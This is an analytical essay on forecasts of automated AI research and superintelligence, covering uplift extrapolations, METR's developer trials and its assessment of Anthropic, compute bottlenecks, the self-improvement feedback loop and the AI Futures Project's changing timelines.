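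The formulas imply that uplift minus one equals *f*/(1 − *f*), which grows exponentially whenever effective compute does. Kwa assumed that compute was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Over his range for *v*, uplift minus one then doubles every 5 to 14 months, with a middle value of about nine. The middle of his range for the share of work automated in January 2026 is 37.5%. From that starting point, a constant nine-month doubling time would give 99% automation in July 2031, about a year before the median of his full simulation.

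### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters turned to uplift and gave less weight to horizons and revenue, though they still used both. Uplift gave them a clearer target, and they expected uplift minus one to stay closer to a simple exponential than the horizon would.

In Kokotajlo's simple version, uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift therefore rises from 2 to 3, 5, 9 and 17, and reaches his target of 20 after about 21 months, in May 2028.

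The choice of uplift target has little effect on the forecast date. The project's full model gives a median uplift of 32 at the AC milestone, and using that as the target would delay the date by less than four months. A target of 10 would bring it forward by about five months. When the forecast used time horizons instead, varying the target across its plausible range moved the date by at least three years.

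A reader of the August update raised the good objection that making human coders faster doesn't show that AI can work without them. If an AI multiplies each engineer's output by 20 but produces nothing alone, a company that dismissed its engineers would produce nothing. Under Kwa's formula, people still do 5% of the tasks at an uplift of 20, and those are presumably the ones hardest for AI. The AI Futures Model handles this by assuming that the curve has a ceiling above 100%. That may well be right, but measurements of uplift can't confirm it, because they come from people who still do part of the work.

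The five-month doubling time is also uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this estimate to 3.5 months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress had been slower.

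He argues that the trend holds even if staff exaggerate, as long as they do so by about the same amount each time. But the two surveys aren't very comparable. The early figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the later one is a geometric mean. And because the early uplift was so close to one, a small error in it has a large effect on the estimated growth. If it was really 1.5, uplift minus one grew sixfold instead of twelvefold.

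### Extrapolating revenue

The revenue method assumes that an AI company's revenue grows exponentially with its models' ability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecaster guesses the leading company's annual revenue when it first has an AC, finds the ECI score that corresponds to that revenue, and estimates when models will reach that score. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the project's forecasters expected a slowdown and used median rates of five- to sevenfold a year. At those rates, a tenfold error in the required revenue moves the forecast date by 14 to 17 months.

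Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely connected to coding ability. It also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers instead of doing research. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project had tried an even simpler extrapolation from the leading AI companies' total revenue, which was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031.

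In August, all three methods gave similar dates for the AC. Kokotajlo found this encouraging because he had chosen the inputs without working out the results first. However, the project admits that its forecasters may have favoured values that fitted their existing views. Each method has at least one input uncertain enough to allow this.

### What happened when METR ran a trial

Uplift would be a better basis for forecasts if researchers knew how large it was. METR tried to measure it in an experiment from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

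METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers were using agents that could carry out whole tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of 1.22, and the new ones took 4% less, an uplift of 1.04. Both confidence intervals included zero effect.

By then, people who relied on AI no longer wanted to work without it, and some refused to take part. METR's pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably made refusals more common. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another did none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had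 taken.

These problems probably hide some of the speed-up, but the missing tasks would have to be a large part of the work to hide most of it. If they took up 30% of a developer's time without AI, and AI made those tasks ten times faster and everything else 5% faster, the developer would be about 1.4 times as fast overall. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried a similar correction with real data and found an overall speed-up of 6%, or about 20% with values deliberately chosen to favour AI.

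The trials are still the most rigorous evidence on uplift, but they are weak evidence about Anthropic in late 2026. The participants worked on open-source projects with the public models of 2025, while Anthropic's staff have newer models, far more compute and a company organised around using them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models do speed developers up and that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

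### Surveys and counts of code

People report much larger gains in surveys. In a survey by METR (2026), the median technical worker reported that AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two differ because AI makes some tasks so quick that people start doing things they wouldn't have bothered with before. Respondents' median estimates of the value multiplier were 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. The first two figures imply that the multiplier minus one doubled about every seven months, whereas the forecast implies a doubling time of 20 months.

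*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses records of METR staff's work to estimate that Claude Code cut the time seven technical employees spent on the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift, because finishing such tasks ten times faster doesn't create ten times as much value.

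Anthropic's staff reported the largest gains. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a median of 2x for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a geometric mean of 4x for Mythos. Todd and Greenblatt both doubt the absolute figures, and Greenblatt estimated the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6x. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's poor judgment of their own speed-up.

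Thomas Kwa tried to avoid self-reports altogether. Anthropic had announced that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) asked what this implied for research output if coding had taken up half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model, the answer is

uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

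The uplift comes out between about 2.75 and 3.1 whether extra code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers must have become extremely fast at coding to produce eight times as much code, which frees most of their coding time for other things. If it is a good substitute, they must be spending nearly all their time on code, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same output.

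The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they used AI. If that holds at Anthropic, and AI helps less with important code than with routine code, Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. Researchers may also be building tools they enjoy but hardly need. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

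Starting Kokotajlo's formula from Greenblatt's 1.6 in August 2026 gives an AC in September 2028, and starting from Kwa's 2.5 gives February 2028. The choice of horizon can shift the date by much more than these seven months. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the doubling time, and estimating that requires good measurements at two dates.

### Faster staff and faster progress

AI progress speeds up by less than the labour uplift, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites Greenblatt's rule that, if compute stays the same, the research speed-up equals the labour uplift raised to the power 0.55. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. This helps reconcile staff reports of large gains with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. In September the company found no sustained doubling of its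 pace of development due to AI, and judged the model far from able to substitute for its researchers and engineers.

Six weeks later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. By Greenblatt's rule, that speedup implies a labour uplift of about 2.6, close to Kwa's estimate from code. The agreement is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the exponent in Greenblatt's rule is a guess and outsiders can't see most of METR's best evidence. The 2.6 figure also covers all research labour, so the uplift on coding alone is probably higher.

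Human attention may limit how much further uplift can rise. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. If employees have to keep reading the results, each additional agent will add less. An AC would have to be reliable enough for the company to use most of its code without anyone reading it.

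### Research taste

Even with an AC, a company would still have to decide which experiments are worth running. This choice matters more as agents become able to write far more experiments than the company has chips to run. In August, Lifland estimated that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. At that ratio, a company that chose experiments as well as a median researcher would need about four times as much compute for experiments to learn as much as a company that chose as well as a top researcher.

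The AI Futures Model therefore treats research taste as a separate skill, which AI must also master to become a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Kwa's simpler model treats the early stages of taste as an extension of the planning that coding already requires, and leaves out anything beyond that. Kokotajlo takes a position between the two. He expects taste to be improving noticeably by the time AI makes coding ten or a hundred times faster, though he calls this a guess.

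Recent tests suggest that taste may not lag far behind coding, at least where results are easy to score. In P-Zero Research's TasteVal, an AI chooses experiments for eight AI research tasks and a fixed coding agent carries them out, so good programming can't make up for poor choices. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 equalled the best human result with less than half of the experimental resources. Earlier results from P-Zero had already persuaded Halstead that human-level taste was closer than he had thought, and he took this as a reason to expect the AC sooner.

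On Anthropic's TASTE test, by contrast, Claude Fable 5 was clearly worse than human researchers at picking the better of two proposals. The tests measure rather different things. In TasteVal, an AI proposes an experiment, sees a score and tries again, as a coding agent does with failing tests. The TASTE proposals concern AI safety research, where it may take months to learn whether an idea was good and there may never be a score. So an AI could be excellent at tuning a training run and still choose a poor research programme.

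Forecasters who expect a SAR soon have to assume that the first kind of taste either carries over to the second or is enough by itself. In one of their November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated taste directly and found that a SAR would probably arrive by the end of 2027 even if progress didn't speed up any further. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic, AI in the median case already had a median researcher's taste in September 2026. They inferred that level from how fast Anthropic seems to be progressing, so AI's taste could be well below it if better coding or something else explains more of the speed-up than the model allows.

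## From automated AI research to superintelligence

Premise 7 is that automated research speeds up progress until it reaches superintelligence. It relies on a feedback loop in which AI researchers build a better AI, which is then a better researcher. If each round takes less time than the last, a company could go from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to superintelligence without adding chips. If each round takes longer, automation produces a burst of progress that fades until the company gets more compute.

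Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides the loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026):

1. A more capable AI supplies more research labour, counting both its amount and its quality.
2. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on the compute available for experiments.
3. More effort produces a more capable AI.

Any of these stages could be weak. A company might gain a million automated researchers but have too few chips to run all their experiments, or it might get far more research done and find that the easy discoveries have already been made.

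### When the loop speeds up

In the simplest case, AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and the speed of research depends only on labour. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But each doubling will probably take more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if it takes less than twice as much.

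Forecasters summarize the balance in one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Then

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Each software doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and dividing by two accounts for research going twice as fast. If *r* is exactly 1, these effects cancel and software improves at a steady exponential rate. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

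| Return *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 49 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 3.6 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 14 months |

The first and last rows use the ends of the range in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden. The middle of their range was about 1.2. The best-known estimate of the return therefore slightly favors acceleration, but the range is so wide that it excludes very little. Even at 1.2, the early doublings speed up rather gradually. Short forecasts depend mostly on a quick first doubling, which could happen if automation multiplied research effort many times over. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, every time in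 the last column would be a sixth as long.

### Chips for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need compute. Ryan Greenblatt's rule, which set the research speed-up equal to labour uplift raised to the power 0.55, comes from a formula with both inputs:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With compute fixed, doubling the labour makes research only 1.46 times as fast. Dividing by 1.46 instead of 2 in the formula for doubling times raises the threshold for acceleration from an *r* of 1 to an *r* of 1.8, so an *r* of 1.2 would no longer be enough.

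Forethought replies that algorithmic improvements have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them. If each doubling of software efficiency also halved the compute needed for an experiment, the threshold would fall back to 1. This argument holds only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments on models of a fixed ability level. Some algorithmic improvements show their value only at large scale, such as the move from Kaplan and colleagues' training advice to Hoffmann and colleagues', and a company with a fixed stock of chips could miss them. Davidson regards this as an open possibility.

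In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far labour can replace compute in AI research. They fitted two versions of an economic model to data on research compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the basic version, compute and labour were substitutes, so a company with enough automated researchers could keep speeding up its research with the chips it had. The second version assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. In that version, compute and labour were complements, so the scarcer one limits progress however much of the other a company has. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about premise 7, depending on an assumption about experiments that outsiders can't check. Records from four companies over about a decade are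 perhaps too limited to settle the question.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The debate about the loop had almost no measurements from inside a leading company until METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

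Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

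Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration would be an artefact of a low starting point. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase in the same way.

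METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen early signs of such contributions.

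Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. It removed evidence including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work.

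Still, Anthropic's private estimates supported the same conclusion. In a public document in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Some close observers had predicted a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

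### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

The day after METR's report came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. She works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps.

| Step | Speed-up | Main assumption |
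|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2 | METR's central estimate is right |
| Algorithmic progress | 2 to 3 | Training compute kept growing at its old rate |
| Research labour, at first | 4 to 9 | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute stayed on trend |
| Research labour, now | About 10 | Months of faster progress have used up easy discoveries |

Overall progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. Total progress has since doubled from two units a year to four, but training compute still adds only one, so algorithms must now add three, which makes algorithmic progress three times as fast as before. If algorithms had originally added two units and compute one, the total would have doubled from three to six, and algorithmic progress would have risen from two units to five, or 2.5 times as fast.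 The two cases therefore give a range of 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widened it to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

For the next step, she assumed that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If compute stays on trend, labour has to quadruple to double the pace of progress and rise ninefold to triple it. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, labour has to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace and 7.4-fold to triple it.

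The last step adds the effect that *r* describes. Before AI helped much, Anthropic kept progress steady by hiring people and adding chips fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. At twice the pace, ideas become harder to find twice as fast, but the company can't hire twice as fast. AI has to fill the widening gap, so the uplift needed to sustain that pace today is larger than the uplift that first doubled it. Cotra's figure of about 10 is a judgement about the size of that gap, and she calls it very uncertain.

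A tenfold uplift in this sense means that each researcher effectively has ten working days for every day that passes. That is more than the output of a ten-person team, because ten people working together get less than ten times as much done as one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of uplift serial labour acceleration, and Greenblatt thought at the time that even a factor of four was very unlikely.

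The earlier figure of 2.6 is too low because it came from applying Greenblatt's rule directly to a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress, which assumes that all progress comes from research. If growth in training compute used to supply a third to a half of the progress and has not sped up, the uplift must be between 3.7 and 4.9, even without allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

Cotra found support for her figure in informal polls at Anthropic, where staff used emoji reactions to report how much the company's best internal model sped up their work. The average in October was about 12. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, which seems right. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly warned that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

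### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

The AI Futures Project used METR's assessment to forecast when a SAR would arrive. Lifland and colleagues started from their estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. (Eighty per cent of a doubling is 1.7 if the causes multiply and 1.8 if they add.) That put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. It also counted against the project's own model, because in August even the most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

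They then tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
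| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model that leaves out any further speed-up from automation. It gives two dates, two months apart, because only one accounts for uncertainty in the parameters.

The uplift method gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential may underestimate progress because it leaves out the effect of automation, but they accept that the self-reports may be too high. The method based on Anthropic's automation figures extrapolates the share of research tasks at each level of automation. Benjamin Todd did a similar extrapolation and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

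The fourth method extrapolates the percentage by which each ECI point raises uplift. If uplift has recently risen sharply while ECI scores rose moderately, that percentage must have grown. Suppose a point once raised uplift by 2% and now raises it by 8%. The method extends this increase linearly, to 14% after another period of the same length. With uplift taken from staff reports, the resulting date is December 2027. If instead there was no meaningful automation a year ago and the whole speed-up has happened since, the recent increase was steeper and the date moves up to July.

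Davidson's simple model predicts superintelligence in about a year, assuming software progress can accelerate on fixed chips. A SAR would have to come before superintelligence. But the assumption about software progress is most of premise 7, so the model can't count as evidence for that premise.

The filtered version of the AI Futures Model is the most elaborate method, and the February date deserves the least confidence. The project ran simulations with a wide range of parameters and discarded those that did not match METR's estimate. In the August forecasts, even the most aggressive settings produced a match in fewer than one run in 25. The remaining runs have unusual parameters, and some may match for the wrong reason. When the project also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the remaining runs had slower growth than those chosen on the November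 figure alone. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They mostly draw on METR's assessment, Anthropic's staff reports and Anthropic's automation figures, so almost everything in the table depends on one company's data. If something other than AI caused the acceleration at Anthropic, most of these dates would change together.

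### More chips, or better researchers?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks there was another cause. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on trend. In Greenblatt's model, twice the trend level of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without help from AI.

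There is also good reason to expect that research compute did grow. When researchers become more productive, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so a sensible company would give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that if a company raises research compute in proportion to AI uplift, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

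Greenblatt's formula shows the size of the effect. Suppose algorithmic progress has become 2.5 times as fast. If experiment compute stayed on trend, labour uplift must be 5.3. If the company raised compute above trend by the same factor as labour, an uplift of 2.5 is enough, since 2.5^0.55 × 2.5^0.45 = 2.5. In the second case, labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

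If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers so productive, AI arguably still caused the extra spending on experiments. Counting it that way is reasonable for predicting next year's progress. But it doesn't show that the feedback loop would work at fixed compute, because a company whose progress depends on extra chips will slow down when it can't get them. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing its research compute over time.

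Tadepalli's other argument is about the size of the uplift. His explainer showed that making every researcher seven times faster would be enough to produce an AI speed-up of about 1.6. Under the same model, a company with that much uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up its best AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

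OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which excludes the benefit GPT-5.2 already provided. METR's second trial found uplifts of at most about 1.2 with the tools of late 2025, and multiplying the two uplifts gives only about 1.6. The survey is from a different company, and people may be poor at judging such trades. But METR's first trial showed that people are also poor at judging how much faster they work with AI, and it is easier to exaggerate in an emoji poll than when asked how much compute or headcount to give up.

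The tenfold figure is probably too high. It depends on METR's central estimate, AI's share of the acceleration, experiment compute having stayed on trend, and an allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. Most doubts about the first three suggest a lower figure. A two- to fivefold uplift would fit the public evidence better, and would still be far more than most forecasters expected for 2026.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 4 models recently caught up with the leaders on many benchmarks. Google's published figures on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If a company can catch up without a speed-up as large as Anthropic's, AI help with research may not yet determine which company leads. This evidence is only suggestive, because Google has a lot of its own compute and may have caught up by spending more. Tadepalli accepts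 that Google's unreleased models are probably still behind.

### A jump that looks like a trend

A faster rise in scores could also come from a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using in early 2026, was far more capable than the Opus models before it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it belonged to a new and larger tier of models. Moving up a tier raises scores once, and progress could then return to a slower pace. A straight line drawn through models from both tiers would make the jump look like a lasting change in speed.

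Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single step up at Mythos and no other change. METR's data from unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible, because time horizons kept rising in the later internal models. Including those models increased the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tested a mixture of the two explanations by redrawing METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and separate trend lines before and after it. The later line was still 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. If the change of slope began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to make use of the new model, the ratio was 1.69. A jump therefore explains some of the acceleration but not most of it.

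These fits use few models, and their author warned that the error bars are very large and that the result could be noise. The author guessed that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice that pace. This would be a more worrying sign of a feedback loop than a constant twofold pace, because the speed-up itself would be growing. The public chart has too few points to distinguish between the two patterns.

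### Does faster research mean accelerating research?

AI could double the pace of research without starting an intelligence explosion, because the pace might then hold steady or fall back as ideas get harder to find. In his September essay, written before METR's assessment, Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, even if research were fully automated and people no longer slowed the work. He expected very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but thought that companies need exponentially more resources to maintain the pace and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

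METR's assessment weakens one part of this argument. Naam had seen no sign of runaway acceleration, and his evidence on the loop's strength included OpenAI's data on research tasks, where AI had done much worse than on benchmarks. Six weeks later, there was a fairly good case that Anthropic, at least, had sped up. But a doubled pace is not runaway acceleration, and the public report does not measure how quickly ideas are becoming harder to find. Naam's factor of five to ten may be too large, but his claim that the loop falls short could hold even if the true factor is much smaller.

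The assessment changed Davidson's view most on the first stage of the loop, from capability to labour, because about two years' worth of ECI progress had apparently produced far more research labour than he had expected. He changed his mind only a little about the second stage, from labour to total effort. The pace of progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour is almost useless without more chips. But compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next twelve months, though it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

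The evidence on the third stage, from effort to capability, slightly supported the loop. If non-AI factors caused some of the acceleration by making progress easier, a given amount of research effort now yields more than people thought. Davidson noticed that sceptics who doubt that AI supplied much extra labour have to explain the faster progress in some other way, and that one such explanation, a higher return on effort, would also strengthen the loop. Sceptics can avoid this problem if another input, such as hiring or compute for experiments, grew faster at the same time, as Tadepalli proposes.

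Davidson came to think that an intelligence explosion was more likely than he had believed but far from inevitable, and he was less convinced than the AI Futures Project. That seems about right. The assessment is much better evidence that research automation is close than that automated research will then keep speeding itself up. The two claims are easy to confuse because both support short forecasts, but an acceleration measured while compute is growing quickly doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. Progress would still be fast if this feedback were weak, because full automation would make research much faster than it is now and companies would keep adding chips.

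### From AI research to everything else

Even if automated AI research creates an accelerating feedback loop, that loop at first produces better AI research, but superintelligence also requires ability in fields that have little to do with training models.

Tadepalli regards this as the main gap in forecasts of superintelligence in 2027. The AI Futures Model treats Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as a later milestone in the same progression as a SAR, so any evidence of faster research automation brings both dates forward. Many people with later forecasts reject this link because they expect progress outside AI research to be delayed by the need for data that a company can't generate on its own computers. An AI can test a new training method overnight, but it may take years to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks or a negotiating strategy keeps the peace. METR's assessment has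 no bearing on this disagreement because it measured Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks.

Those who expect the step to be short argue that automated researchers would do an enormous amount of AI research in a brief time. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to make so much progress in a single year that AI would soon match the best human experts in every field. Automated researchers could work directly on the skills AI still lacks. They might find better learning methods, which a surgeon or a diplomat shows are possible by learning from far fewer examples than a language model does. They could also build simulations or get more out of old records.

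This reply is strongest for fields with plenty of unused data, such as law or engineering design, and weakest where nobody has made the necessary observations yet. A better learner needs less data, but no amount of intelligence can produce the result of a ten-year trial in a week. But TED-AI only has to match human experts, who face the same limits. It has to judge the available evidence as well as the best cardiologist, who doesn't know how the trial will end either. Slow data is therefore less of an obstacle to reaching TED-AI than to the scientific and economic changes that people often expect to follow it.

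The remaining difficulty is teaching judgement in work where feedback is slow or vague. Developers can reward a model for a faster training run, but they have no similar score for good advice to a government, and research taste in AI may not carry over to other subjects. Because so little is known about this, published estimates of the time from automated coding to superintelligence are uncertain. In the AI Futures Model, that interval is very sensitive to how much AI's research taste improves with each doubling of effective compute. A large enough gap between a SAR and TED-AI could also lengthen the interval to more than six and a half years.

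## What forecasters have concluded and how their forecasts have fared

Any forecast date depends on all these uncertain premises, and people who know the evidence well still disagree by a decade or more. It therefore helps to know how their earlier forecasts turned out. The AI Futures Project has an unusually detailed public record because its members publish new dates several times a year and usually explain what changed their minds.

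### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had given by January 2026. The table adds the project's later updates. Dates without a stated probability are medians, meaning the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived by then.

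| Forecast made | Automated coding | SAR | TED-AI | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland: 2030 (superhuman coder) | | Kokotajlo: 2028; Lifland: 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | | | Kokotajlo: end of 2029; Lifland: 2033 | New evidence, and corrections to the model |
| November 2025 | | | Kokotajlo: 2030; Lifland: 2035 | Evidence for Kokotajlo, a new model for Lifland |
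| December 2025 and January 2026 | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 (AC) | | Kokotajlo: December 2030; Lifland: January 2035 | New model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 (AC) | | Both about 1.5 years earlier | New evidence |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 | Little change | New methods, with similar results |
| November 2026 | | All forecasters: probably in 2027 | 35% to 65% before 2028 | New evidence |

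Lifland revised his forecast in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model that titotal had criticised and partly because of METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. Kokotajlo revised his in August after talking with Ryan Greenblatt, who had just lengthened his own forecast. By November, Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario.

The December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. The AI Futures Project said at the time that its views had changed more because of better modelling than because of new evidence. The result clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition that an Automated Coder was no more than five years away. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model.

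The evidence from 2026 favoured his intuition. In April the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier because the time horizons METR measures had kept growing at the fast pace and coding agents had become much more useful. Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who had repeated their predictions of early automation.

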